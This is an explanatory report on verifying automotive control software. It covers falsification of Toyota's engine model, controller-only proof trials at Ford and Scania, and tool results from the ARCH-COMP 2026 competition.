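An engineer first writes the requirement as a formula, for example that the error in the air-fuel ratio must always stay below 0.05, or 5%. The engineer then describes the possible inputs with a few numbers, such as how far and how often the driver presses the pedal. The program picks values for these numbers, simulates a drive and gives the run a score, called its robustness. Here the score is 0.05 minus the largest error during the run. A run whose error peaks at 0.03 scores 0.02, meaning the error stayed at least 0.02 below the limit throughout.

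Next, the optimiser changes the inputs and simulates again, looking for a lower score. If pressing the pedal harder gives a peak of 0.045, the score falls to 0.005. Both runs satisfy the requirement, so a pass-or-fail test would give them the same result, but the lower score suggests that pressing even harder may lead to a violation. A peak of 0.06 gives a score of −0.01. A negative score means the requirement is violated, so the program stops. If it finds no violation, it continues until it reaches a limit on the number of simulations.

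Kapinski and colleagues demonstrated this on an engine model that included the variable delay. They described each 50-second drive by the height and period of the pedal presses, the engine speed, and a sensor error of up to 1%. The ratio had to stay within 2% of its target from one second after the engine entered normal mode. Two academic programs found violations, S-TaLiRo in about 400 seconds and Breach in about 30 seconds.

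The Illinois group had proved a 2% limit on Model 3, but the results don't conflict. The proof allowed the controller one second to recover after the throttle opened, whereas the Toyota requirement allowed no recovery time after each press. The proof also covered a model with no delay. An engineer therefore couldn't have used the proof to determine whether the more detailed model met its requirement, but the search would have produced a counterexample within minutes.

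Falsification suited Toyota because it only requires running the model, so it can handle look-up tables, delays and old code if the simulator can. Toyota's engineers already ran simulations at several stages of development, and each violation the method found gave them a specific run that they could replay to find the cause. The group could also use falsification when requirements were missing. In the method of Jin, Donzé and colleagues, an engineer supplies a template such as "the error always stays below c". A program estimates c from simulations, searches for a run that violates the resulting requirement, and raises c each time it finds one. The result describes what the design does, so an engineer still has to decide whether that is what it should do.

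The method proves nothing when it finds no violation, and it can't find a fault that needs an input outside the chosen description. For example, a search limited to regular pedal pulses will miss a fault that appears only when two quick taps follow a slow release. Jin and colleagues also warn that optimisation becomes much harder when a model has many discrete parts. A small change in the pedal input may then leave the score unchanged, leaving the optimiser no direction to follow.

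Kapinski and colleagues rated each method's readiness for industry from 1 to 5. They gave S-TaLiRo and Breach a 4, meaning ready for use in industry but not yet commercial. They gave a 1 to both methods for proving properties of a model that includes the plant, and considered them suitable only for small models. They had helped develop such methods, so they had no obvious reason to underrate them.

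### Using the simulator as the model

If a firm can't write down clean equations but has a good simulator, a tool could perhaps use the simulator instead. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool built on this idea. The user supplies a simulator and a list of possible mode changes, with the earliest and latest time for each. DryVR runs the simulator from several starting points and then, like C2E2, expands each run to cover nearby ones.

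C2E2 calculates from the equations how fast neighbouring runs can separate. DryVR has no equations, so it estimates this rate from simulations. It compares pairs of runs at many moments and fits a bound that holds for every comparison. Fan and colleagues show that if the tool draws at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, then with probability 1 − δ the bound fails for less than a fraction ε of cases. With ε and δ both set at 1%, that means 461 samples.

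The guarantee is weaker than a proof. The safety result follows if the fitted bound is correct, but the bound is only probably correct, and only for most cases. The formula also assumes independent samples, and moments from the same run are not independent. Better evidence comes from a test on 1,000 new simulations per mode, in which bounds fitted to more than 20 runs held at over 99.9% of the points. That is very accurate for an estimate, but a safety proof needs the bound to hold everywhere, and the remaining points could include the rare behaviour that engineers want a proof to rule out. The simulator may also be wrong about the car, as the stopping-car model was about the worn brakes.

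In exchange, DryVR verified Model 2 of the benchmark in 217 seconds on a laptop. For one set of driving patterns, it showed that the air-fuel ratio stays between 14.6 and 14.8 after four seconds in normal mode. Model 1 needed a different method. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, simulated code generated from the model and concluded that the requirements hold for at least 98% of possible starting conditions.

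Across the three versions, the guarantee gets weaker as the model becomes more realistic.

| Version | Features of the engine model | Method | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | Polynomial equations, continuous controller | C2E2 (Duggirala and colleagues) | Proof for two driving patterns over 20 seconds |
| Model 2 | Nonlinear equations, controller that updates at intervals | DryVR (Fan and colleagues) | Safe for the listed mode changes if the estimated bound is correct |
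| Model 1 | Look-up tables, delays, switches | Statistical simulation (Roohi and colleagues) | Requirements hold for at least 98% of starting conditions |

### Toyota's practice since then

In a May 2015 talk, *Simulation-Guided Verification and Validation for Large-Scale Automotive Control Systems*, Ito (2015), an engineer at the Toyota Technical Center, described Toyota's continuing effort to move simulation-based methods from research into ordinary work. Ito said the methods had produced promising results in some cases where formal methods could not be applied, but also reported gaps between what they could do and what people expected of them.

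Engineers at Toyota Motor Corporation then combined falsification with proof, but used proof only on the software. *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues, 2016) begins with a fault that had appeared in a sensor-calibration module during development, under a rare operating pattern. Analysing that module with a model checker had taken 560 minutes of work, half of it spent relating the tool's counterexamples to the behaviour of the whole system.

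Some counterexamples could never happen in a car. In one, the atmospheric pressure was 3.5 bar, over three times the normal value. A model checker that analyses only the module cannot rule this out, because the limits on air pressure come from the physical system. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole engine to estimate the range of each input, and ran the model checker within those ranges. They then used Breach to search for a full simulation that reached the bad state.

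The engineers tried the combined method on production engine software with 300,000 lines of C code, after planting a fault that appeared only when several modules were in a specific combination of states. The method found the fault more than 20 minutes faster than falsification alone. This was one planted fault, and the engineers were testing their own method. A clean result from the model checker would not have been a proof about the engine, because the input ranges came from a limited number of simulations. But the method made a formal tool useful on a real production system without anyone having to write equations for the engine.

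There is less evidence from later years. In slides from 2023, the Toyota Research Institute of North America listed requirements, testing, verification and certification of closed-loop systems among its research topics, and used the air-fuel ratio as an example of something to test. Slides from a research group are weak evidence of what production teams did, even in that year. None of these accounts describes a closed-loop proof of a controller that Toyota sold. Toyota's engineers probably still rely on simulation and physical testing in 2026, with falsification on some projects, but this is inferred from the older evidence.

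### How much the modelling burden explains

Toyota's experience is strong evidence that modelling is an obstacle in its own right. Toyota had specialists who knew the methods, direct contact with tool builders and a reason to want verification, since carmakers were recalling more vehicles over control software. Even so, the specialists proved properties only of models they had heavily simplified.

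The engine example may not generalise far. The group published its models partly to challenge the tools, so it had reason to include difficult features. The stakes were also lower than in collision avoidance, since a brief error in the fuel mixture wastes fuel or adds to pollution, and this gives a firm less reason to pay for certainty.

The accuracy a model needs also depends on the tolerance in the requirement. An engine requirement may allow an error of only 2%, so the model has to be more accurate than that, and an accurate engine model needs the delays and tables that the tools can't handle. A much cruder model is enough for stopping a car. If engineers know only that the brakes deliver at least 4.5 m/s², they can put that figure into the rule and have the car brake earlier to allow for the uncertainty. A rough model therefore works when the controller can keep a wide safety margin,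 but not when the requirement is tight.

But the tools had trouble even with some simple motion. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), Roohi, Kaur and colleagues described cars on a straight road that keep a safe distance, using a rule much like the one for the stopping car. The main complication was that each car sees the others with a short delay. They examined nine automatic tools and could not state the problem in any of them. Other researchers had already proved by hand that a simplified version was safe.

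The burden of modelling the physics is a good explanation for the lack of proofs about engines, where the physics is complicated and the tolerances are tight. It explains less about collision avoidance, where a crude model may be enough and theorem provers can handle the rules. Most carmakers do without closed-loop proofs there too, so something else must also be holding them back.

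## Controller-only trials at Ford and Scania

A firm that can't model the physics can still check the control software alone, since the software is already precisely defined and commercial tools can read it. If modelling the physics were the only serious obstacle, such checks should have become routine. Ford tried them for two years and the Swedish truck maker Scania for eight, but neither reported using them widely afterwards.

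In *A Critical Analysis of Model-Based Formal Verification Efforts within the Automotive Industry*, Rao, McMurran and Jones (2008) reviewed six years in which one of them had worked with several car companies to apply formal tools to designs. They were concerned that carmakers were spreading features over more and more control units, which might interact in unintended ways.

### What a controller-only proof says about the vehicle

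A model checker for code can treat the stopping car's speed and distance readings as arbitrary numbers and show that the program always commands braking when the rule requires it. The result covers every input, including combinations that testers would be unlikely to try, and it needs no equations of motion. The check would catch coding errors such as typing "<" instead of "≤" or using an outdated speed reading.

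A controller-only proof would not catch a mistake in the requirement itself. If the written requirement ignores the delay between control cycles, code that follows it exactly passes the proof, and the car can still hit an obstacle.

Leaving out the plant also produces false alarms, like the one involving an impossible air pressure in Toyota's sensor module. Engineers can prevent these alarms by limiting the inputs, but each limit is an assumption about the physics that the proof does not verify.

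A closed-loop proof usually concerns a model of the controller, though, so someone still has to show that the real code obeys the rule in that model. A controller-only proof can do this, so Ford and Scania were attempting one of the two proofs a full guarantee would need.

### A braking fault that involved the plant

A case from the Japanese supplier Hitachi shows that verifying a controller without the physical system it controls can miss faults. Ishigooka, Saissi and colleagues describe a fault that had appeared in a driving test of a commercial car in *Practical Use of Formal Verification for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, an undated paper that cites work from 2013.

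Two control units operated the brakes. One set the hydraulic pressure according to the pedal position. The other, the stability control, took over during a skid by closing a valve and pumping oil from the first unit's side. The fault occurred only when hard braking was followed by a skid at high speed. Stability control then used more oil than the first unit's diagnostic program had predicted, so the pressure no longer matched the pedal position. The program diagnosed an oil leak and started a fail-safe, in which a motor pulled the brake pedal and the car braked without the driver's command.

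A controller-only check could have proved that the fail-safe starts whenever the mismatch exceeds its threshold, as the designers presumably intended. But showing that a mismatch can arise without a leak requires a model of the oil.

Ishigooka and colleagues wrote simplified versions of the control software and the hydraulics and joined them into a program of about 2,000 lines. They then used symbolic execution, which follows each path through a program and works out which inputs lead to it. They didn't have to write a hybrid automaton because they could use the plant code that Simulink generates for hardware-in-the-loop tests.

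The engineers had to simplify the inputs because the available tools couldn't treat floating-point numbers as unknowns, so the pedal and the skid were each either on or off. Each run lasted five seconds. The search found the fault in 31 minutes when the inputs could change every two seconds, and in just over nine hours when they could change every second. When they could change every tenth of a second, it found nothing within a day. The engineers knew the fault in advance and chose these intervals by trial and error. The study is good evidence that the fault lies in the interaction of software and hydraulics, but weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown fault.

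### Two years at Ford

Ford and RWTH Aachen University studied whether formal verification could fit into Ford's process for developing mass-production controllers. They tried it on three prototype features that were not safety-critical.

The team checked the first, a park assistant, with Simulink Design Verifier. The engineer draws each requirement as extra blocks in the diagram, and the tool searches for inputs that violate it. The team wrote 41 formal properties for a model that had already been tested. According to *Formal Verification of Automotive Simulink Controller Models*, which reports the trial, the tool was hard to use successfully because what it offered did not match what industry typically needs. The paper proposes changes to the tools and to how firms develop systems and write requirements.

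The second trial used BTC EmbeddedPlatform, a commercial tool for checking C code, on two features. One decided when to disconnect the engine from the wheels so that the car could coast and save fuel, and the other calculated the clutch torque. Simulink generated about 7,000 lines of C for the two features, and Ford supplied 112 requirements in Word documents.

The researchers found 35 of the 112 requirements ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and clarified them with Ford's engineers as far as they could before running the tool. The code violated 20 requirements, and the team could not reach a verdict on 24. For 29, the tool gave only a bounded proof, which covers a fixed number of steps from the start. If these groups don't overlap, the tool fully proved that the code met the remaining 39, about a third of the total.

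A bounded proof can cover very little driving time. The software ran once every 10 milliseconds, so the 151 steps the tool reached in one comparison covered about a second and a half. That was with fixed calibration parameters, the numbers that engineers tune for each vehicle. The two features had 204 of them, and when the researchers let them vary, the tool reached only eight steps in the same computing time. Varying them was still useful, because five clutch requirements that had held with one set of numbers failed with others. To make the checks easier, the team had also shortened the requirements' time limits from as long as five seconds to 50 milliseconds.

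The tool worked better on smaller pieces of code. It could give only bounded proofs for ten requirements on a part of the coasting feature, but it proved all ten completely when the researchers extracted the relevant 350 or so lines. However, the extracted lines no longer had the surrounding code that kept their inputs within range, so a violation found in such a piece might never occur in the whole feature.

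*Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (Berger, Nellen and colleagues, 2019) looks back on both trials and names the requirements as the most serious practical obstacle. Roughly half of them had turned out to be flawed. The hard part was finding out what condition a requirement described. Expressing it in logic was rarely a problem, since 165 of the 177 properties the team wrote for the three features state simply that some condition holds at every time step. One typical requirement called for a signal "with hysteresis", meaning that it switches on at an upper threshold and off at a lower one so that it doesn't flicker. The requirement didn't specify whether a value exactly on a threshold counted or which state the signal starts in.

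Each tool also had its own input language, so the team had to formalise every requirement twice and risked small differences between the two versions. Berger and colleagues built a prototype that lets engineers write a requirement once, in restricted English, and translates it for both tools. They called it a proof of concept with many open problems.

### Open-source tools on the same code

The Aachen group then tested whether free tools could do the same job. In *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020) ran eleven model checkers from an annual contest for such tools on the coasting and clutch code. They split the requirements into 179 properties and allowed two hours of computing time for each.

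BTC's tool decided 143 of the properties, or 80%, on a slower computer. No other tool decided more than about 20%. Most decided 5% or fewer, and two decided none.

The group then made what they called an almost trivial change to CBMC, one of the free tools, which normally searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps. They added k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k steps from an arbitrary state and checks that it holds at the next one. Together with a search of the first k steps, this proves the property for runs of any length. CBMC's share rose from 20% to 63%.

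The change worked because Ford's generated code has a simple structure, a single endless loop that calls one function at each step. Much of the gap therefore came from a poor fit between the tools and the code, and little from the limits of the mathematics. Ford's confidentiality rules kept Westhofen and colleagues from publishing the code, so other researchers can't adapt their tools to it.

The tools also gave conflicting results. Slides by Westhofen and colleagues list 21 properties for which one tool reported a proof and another a violation, along with 11 faults in the tools. In the earlier trial, BTC's tool mishandled invalid floating-point values, which could lead to wrong verdicts until the company corrected the error. A firm that wants to replace testing with proof has to trust the tool that produces the proof, and results like these give it reason to keep testing.

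### Eight years at Scania

Scania writes most of its software itself, and much of it is safety-critical. *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (2018), by Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues, describes six studies there. People with some experience of formal methods did the work, much of it in master's theses, with help from researchers.

| Software | Method | Requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
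| Steering with two hydraulic circuits | Proof of annotated C code | 27, of which 14 suited the method | 10 proved, 4 left for lack of time |
| Calculation of torque losses | Proof of annotated C code | 1 safety-critical property | Not proved |
| Monitor for a planetary clutch | Proof of annotated C code | 1 | No proof result given |
| Fuel-level display | Simulink Design Verifier and UPPAAL | 7 | Design Verifier finished all 7, in 1 to 238 seconds; time ran out for some in UPPAAL |
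| The same steering software | Automatic tests from formal requirements | 32, of which 21 could be formalised | Missed 2 of 10 planted errors; the existing tests missed 3 |
| Safety goal for the steering | Check that detailed requirements imply the goal | 1 goal, broken down in several levels | The check gave useful feedback, but formalising the goal was very hard |

Nyberg and colleagues wrote that they had "failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale". Several of them worked at Scania and wanted the methods to succeed, which makes the admission more credible.

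In the steering study, the effort went into writing contracts for the C functions. A contract lists what a function may assume when it starts and what it must deliver when it ends. The tool proves the functions one by one, relying on the contracts of the others. Scania's requirements applied only to the main function, but all ten functions needed contracts. The team tried to avoid some of this work by merging helper functions into their callers. Checking the original version had taken less than three minutes, but the checks on some merged versions hadn't finished after hours.

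Verification of the torque calculation failed because the proof tool, VCC, could not handle floating-point arithmetic, which is common in Scania's code, and because the module had no precise specification. For the fuel-level display, UPPAAL was faster than Design Verifier, but it did not support fixed-point or floating-point numbers, and engineers had to rebuild the software by hand as a timed automaton, a notation few of them knew. Design Verifier worked on the existing diagram and the engineers found it easy to use, but it took nearly four minutes to check one requirement on a simple system, so the team doubted that it could handle larger ones.

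Requirements caused trouble in all the studies. At Scania, they were so unclear that Nyberg and colleagues read the code to find out what they meant, then wondered whether they had only proved that the code does what it does. The Aachen researchers had also consulted Ford's code to settle small questions. They could have mistaken a fault in the code for a requirement, so the true number of violations may be higher than 20.

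Nyberg and colleagues list 17 obstacles and 8 enablers. Some of the obstacles come from how Scania works. It relies more on its engineers' knowledge than on documents, changes some of its software every week, and has a lot of old code that was not written with proof in mind. Most of its programmers trained as mechanical or electrical engineers. Managers generally favoured formal verification but underestimated the effort. They would also have had to hire specialists for a method that competitors were not using and that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, only recommends. Nyberg and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because industry wants to see the methods work before making the investment they need in order to work.

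### Which obstacles a plant model would leave in place

Adding a plant model would change the requirements problem but not solve it. One statement about the vehicle, such as that it never hits the obstacle, can be clearer than dozens of rules about signals. Hitachi's engineers needed only one property, that the brakes don't engage unless requested. Even that property needed a time limit, because brake force keeps rising briefly after the driver lets go. They settled on 500 milliseconds by raising the limit until the false alarms stopped. Scania found that requirements were harder to formalise the further they were from the code, so a few requirements about the whole vehicle could take as much work as many about its software.

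Floating-point arithmetic would also remain a problem. A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X works with exact real numbers, so its proof of the stopping rule doesn't cover rounding in the code that implements the rule. Someone would still need a code checker that handles floating-point numbers well.

Tool integration would probably be harder with a hybrid-systems tool, which would add a third input language and a plant model that somebody has to translate. Ford's team struggled with two input languages even though both tools could read material that Ford already had. Frequent software changes and the cost of specialists would remain problems.

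### The faults found and the work it took

Finding 20 violations at Ford was the best result of these trials. All 20 came from the Simulink diagrams, not the code generator. They included wrong comparison signs and uses of the wrong version of an input, such as a smoothed one. Ford and the researchers resolved them all.

The practical importance of the 20 violations is harder to judge. Neither feature was safety-critical, and four violations came from short delays of a kind engineers often accept. In one case the code was right and the requirements document was wrong, because a programmer had corrected the error only in the code. The team did not report how many of the violations Ford's ordinary tests would have caught.

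The researchers spent more than 70% of the project's time analysing and formalising requirements, and expected car engineers without their training to need much longer. This work exposed the 35 flawed requirements before the tool had checked any code. A firm could get that benefit by writing its requirements more carefully, without proving anything, and Nyberg and colleagues made the same point about Scania. At Ford, the tool then found most violations within seconds, but if it did not complete a full proof within about a minute, it usually never did. Ford got more out of clear requirements and quick fault-finding than out of guarantees, much as Toyota did with falsification.

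Scania's trial produced less evidence of benefit than Ford's. The only defect Nyberg and colleagues report from the steering proofs is a possible contradiction between two requirements. Verification caught one more of ten planted errors than the existing tests did, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither firm published the hours spent, so nobody can work out a cost per fault.

These trials show that the burden of modelling the physics can't be the only reason industry rarely uses hybrid-systems verification, since firms had serious trouble even without it. They are weaker evidence about demand for closed-loop proof. Leaving out the plant makes a proof easier but also less valuable, because it no longer shows whether the vehicle is safe.

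The Aachen researchers expected in 2018 that carmakers' use of formal verification would grow slowly but steadily. Work on Scania's code has continued. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) concerns the software modules in its trucks, which suit contract-based proof because they contain no recursion or unbounded loops. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (2024) combines a language model that writes car software with Frama-C, a proof tool that Scania's team had also tried. Language models may come to write much of the code and contracts, but someone at the firm still has to decide what an ambiguous requirement means. There appears to be no public report since 2024 that Ford or Scania routinely proves its production software correct, though some use may have gone unreported because carmakers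 publish little about their internal processes.

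## Competitions and head-to-head tests of the tools

Ford and Scania mostly tried software checkers, so their trials are weak evidence about the quality of hybrid-systems tools. In 2016, Toyota's group rated methods for proving closed-loop models at 1 out of 5 for industrial readiness. Researchers compare the tools every year in a contest called ARCH-COMP, and its 2026 results are a good test of whether that low rating still holds.

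### How the contest works

ARCH-COMP is part of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems and had its tenth edition in 2026. The organisers call it a friendly competition and don't rank the tools. Each category has its own problems, and the participating developers write a joint report on each one.

The developers also help choose the problems. Entrants in the nonlinear category agreed on theirs through discussion and preferred to keep the previous year's. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, warn that the compromises made in choosing the problems may favour some tools. Developers then choose the settings for their own tool and submit it in a form others can run. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, reran the tools entered in three categories and judged them all repeatable.

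The results therefore show what a tool can do when its own developers run it on a problem they have already seen. An engineer at a car supplier would probably do worse. If the developers made a serious attempt, a failure is stronger evidence of a limit, but sometimes they had no time.

The number of entrants has fallen in the category for linear models, in which each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs. *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Althoff, Bak and colleagues, 2018) lists nine entrants, including SpaceEx, Flow* and C2E2. Eight tools entered in 2020 and four in 2021. Only CORA and JuliaReach, an open-source reachability tool, entered in 2025 and 2026.

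Entering takes unpaid work, so a missing tool may still work. The decline is stronger evidence that tools lack support than that they lack capability. A carmaker that builds a process around a tool needs someone to maintain it for many years, and university groups often move on to other projects. Other categories have held up better. The nonlinear category had six tools in 2020 and six in 2026, though not the same six. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) also lists four tools in a category for neural-network controllers, and four in one for systems whose variables change at constant rates within each mode.

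### Linear models

Size alone is no longer the main obstacle to verifying linear models. One of the eight problems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) concerns heat spreading through a solid block. With a grid of 50 points in each direction, the model has 125,000 variables, and CORA verified it in about 20 minutes. Neither CORA nor the other tool solved the version with a million variables. By comparison, in 2011 Alur cited a helicopter model with 28 variables as an achievement. But the heat model never switches between modes, and the organisers describe it as an academic example.

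A brake problem comes closer to what car suppliers build. A motor pushes a brake caliper against a disk, and a digital controller corrects the motor 10,000 times a second. The tools have to show that the caliper never reaches its target position during the first tenth of a second. The model has only four variables and a clock, but it makes 1,001 discrete steps in that time. CORA took 23 seconds and JuliaReach 0.1 seconds. Researchers had simplified the original Simulink model, then linearised it, before running the tools on it.

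The randomly generated problems are the most useful for judging everyday use. The contest's server generates them, so developers can't tune their tools in advance. Althoff and colleagues introduced them because most users have neither the knowledge nor the time to tune reachability tools. CORA solved all six sizes, from 10 to 5,000 variables, in under a minute each. JuliaReach solved the problems with 10 and 50 variables, crashed on a case with 100, and solved none of the three larger sizes.

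CORA's result is progress on the complaint that engineers must choose settings unrelated to their system. However, the random problems contain no mode switches, so they aren't hybrid. CORA's developers still set the time steps by hand on the spacecraft, drivetrain, gearbox and brake problems, which do have mode switches.

### Nonlinear models

Six tools were run on seven nonlinear problems in 2026. Two of the problems are hybrid according to the report's abstract, but three are according to its list of problems. In one problem, taken from automated driving, a car follows a planned path through a recorded traffic scene while its controller corrects for steering disturbances and measurement errors. The tool has to show that the car hits nothing and that the controller never commands more steering or acceleration than the car can deliver. Five variables describe the car and five more describe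 the plan.

Three of the six tools solved the benchmark, in times from 32 to 573 seconds. JuliaReach was the fastest, but it can't represent disturbances that vary over time. Its developers assumed that each disturbance was unknown but constant, so they proved a weaker result than the teams behind CORA and DynIbex, a tool that encloses solutions in intervals. Even 32 seconds is much too long to check each new path while driving, although it would be acceptable during design.

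In another problem, a spacecraft with a three-mode controller approaches a space station. The craft may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes into the flight, and after that it must drift past without touching the station. The same three tools solved this problem. A fourth, Ariadne, could not finish because the uncertain abort time produced too many separate trajectories. The original specification limited the speed near the station to 0.05 metres per second. A counterexample showed that the design could not meet this limit, so the organisers relaxed it to 0.055.

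The running times below come from the linear and nonlinear categories.

| Problem | Variables | Period covered | CORA | JuliaReach | DynIbex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path (nonlinear) | 10 | One traffic scene | 152 s | 32 s | 573 s |
| Spacecraft that may abort its approach (nonlinear) | 4 | 200 minutes | 37 s | 61 s | 141 s |
| Brake with a digital controller (linear) | 4 and a clock | 0.1 s | 23 s | 0.1 s | Not entered |
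| Drivetrain with play in the gears (linear) | 51 | 2 s | 227 s | 0.009 s | Not entered |
| Heat in a block (linear) | 125,000 | 40 time units | 1,193 s | 3,180 s, checking fixed instants only | Not entered |

Results often vary more between tools than between problems. On the drivetrain, JuliaReach was about 25,000 times as fast as CORA. On a pair of coupled oscillators with five variables, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds, CORA took 571, and Ariadne did not finish. CORA's developers had to split the set of starting states into 13 parts and insert two artificial switching surfaces by hand. An engineer who had only one of these tools and didn't know such tricks could easily conclude that a solvable problem could not be solved.

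Most of the proofs also cover only a fixed period, such as the brake's tenth of a second. On one problem, CORA proved that three vehicles following each other keep their minimum distance for all time, even though they sometimes lose radio contact. Its developers slightly enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds and showed that the vehicles always return to the enlarged set, after which the same motions repeat.

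### Theorem proving

A chemical-reaction problem in the nonlinear category shows how differently a theorem prover works. Three substances with concentrations x, y and z react according to

x′ = −0.4x + βyz, y′ = 0.4x − βyz − γy², z′ = γy²

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The contest asks how precisely a tool can track x + y + z up to time 40. Adding the three equations cancels every term on the right, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X found this proof in 0.2 seconds, and it holds for every β and γ and for all time. The reachability tools took between 25 seconds and nearly two hours and could only enclose the sum in a narrow interval. Few engineering requirements have such a convenient invariant, however.

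The theorem-proving category includes more realistic examples. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested KeYmaera X on eight larger case studies: three on train control, three on aircraft collision avoidance and two on robot collision avoidance. The tool proved all eight when given a proof script that a person had written for each problem. It proved five when given hints, such as a loop invariant, and five when given only the model and the requirement.

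KeYmaera X checked the finished proof scripts in 9 seconds on average and 31 at most, but nobody reported how long the scripts took to write. The three problems that needed scripts involve harder arithmetic. The tool proved the other five of the eight automatically. That rate probably overstates how well it would do on a firm's new design, because the examples have not changed since 2019 and the developers have had years to improve the tool on them.

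KeYmaera X automatically proved 85 of 141 small problems with continuous motion and no switching, up from 59 the year before. The harder case studies showed no such gain, and Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements' potential there is "not yet truly realized". They hope to use language models to write more of the proofs.

The 2026 reports also show that updates can make research software worse. On the same 141 problems, the number that KeYmaera X proved with hints fell from 96 to 56 after its developers changed the command-line interface. In the traffic problem, the tool completed its proof but rejected the result because of a bug its developers introduced when moving it to a newer version of its programming language. Neither fault makes a false proof more likely, but a firm that repeats its checks after every software change would find such losses hard to accept.

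Only five of the theorem-proving problems come from Simulink or its companion Stateflow, which engineers use to draw state machines. These problems are small and include charts with one or two states, delay blocks and a simple cruise control. HHLPy, a prover developed mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, verified all five. The team translated the diagrams automatically, then wrote the requirements and invariants by hand and told the prover which rules to use for the differential equations.

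The same team also verified a water tank from Simulink's own documentation, in which a controller opens and closes a valve. No single invariant covered the whole motion, so the researchers split the equation into three cases, one for a rising level and two for different speeds of falling. HHLPy then automatically checked more than 690 statements and showed that the level stays between 190 and 1,100. Simulink models can therefore be translated for verification, which removes some of the duplicate modelling that Alur complained about in 2011. But finding the invariants still takes a specialist, even for a simple example like this one.

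### Falsification

The falsification category is the closest to what Toyota's engineers found useful. Georgios Fainekos, who co-wrote the category's report, works at Toyota Motor North America and belongs to the team behind Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of a tool that Toyota's group had tried on its engine model. Toyota therefore still takes part in the research, but this doesn't show that its production teams use the method.

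*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools that search simulations for violations of a requirement. The models include an automatic transmission, Toyota's 2014 engine benchmark, five cars in a line, a magnet levitated by a neural network, an F-16's ground-avoidance system, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Because most of the searches involve chance, each tool made ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Khandait then reran the teams' submitted inputs to confirm the violations, where the checking software supported the model.

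The report also includes a baseline that performs surprisingly well even though it picks inputs at random and learns nothing from the results. Excluding five artificial models, the version of the contest that fixes the form of the inputs has 24 requirements. Random search violated 15 of them in all ten attempts, usually within a few dozen simulations and with an average of no more than about 470 for any requirement. It violated four others in some attempts and the remaining five in none. Ordinary simulation with varied inputs would therefore have exposed most of these faults, which helps to explain why firms see little need for anything more elaborate.

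The remaining requirements separate the tools more clearly. One, for the transmission, is that the car's speed stays below 120 during the first 20 seconds. Random search found no violation in 15,000 simulations. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool that learns from each simulation how to choose the next input, found a violation in every attempt, after about 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, a new entrant that uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, found one in the first simulation of every attempt.

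GLLMPro's developers kept the original signal names in the prompts, so the language model could presumably guess, as an experienced engineer would, that full throttle and no brake gives the highest speed. Such guesses helped less on a requirement about how long the transmission stays in fourth gear after shifting up, where GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average and random search needed 48.

The contest's three requirements for Toyota's engine model limit the error in the air-fuel ratio to 0.7% or 0.8%. These limits are much tighter than the 2% in the Toyota group's earlier demonstration, so a violation doesn't mean the engine design is bad. Random search never found a violation of the requirement on quick pedal movements, but most of the tools that tried it needed either fewer than ten simulations or about a hundred. The high-power requirement was harder. FlexiFal and ForeSee found a violation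 in every attempt, while random search and several other tools never did.

No tool found a violation of the requirement that the steam condenser's pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds, which leaves open whether the design satisfies it.

One program, Part-X, tries to fill that gap by estimating what share of the possible inputs violates a requirement. For the condenser, its upper limit was 0.0027%, at 95% confidence. Such estimates would be valuable evidence for a firm if they were reliable, but others in the same table look wrong. For a transmission requirement about second gear, Part-X gave an upper limit of zero to the precision shown, although it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random search needed about 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same requirement, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate it. Khandait and colleagues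 chose not to analyse these estimates in depth.

### Testing against model checking on aerospace models

The competitions put tools that search for requirement violations and tools that prove requirements hold in separate categories. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) tests both approaches on the same industrial models. An unnamed large aerospace and defence company supplied 11 Simulink models with 92 requirements. The company had planted faults of the kinds its engineers often make and used the models to judge tools that vendors offered it.

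The testing method was a simple form of falsification, with 30 searches for each requirement and a limit of 150 simulations per search. The model checker was QVTrace, a commercial tool that turns the model and the negation of the requirement into logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether both can be true at once. If they can't, the requirement holds. If the problem is too large, QVTrace does a bounded check instead, which covers only a fixed number of steps from the start.

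| Model | Requirements | Violations found by testing | Proved by the checker | Violations found by the checker | Checker reached no full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with autopilot | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 (could not translate the model) |
| Two connected tanks | 32 | 11 | 19 | 3 | 10 |
| State machine that engages an autopilot | 13 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller without its plant | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
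| Seven other models | 26 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 40 | 41 | 23 | 28 |

Testing found every violation the checker found and 17 more. The checker also proved 41 requirements. Together, the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements.

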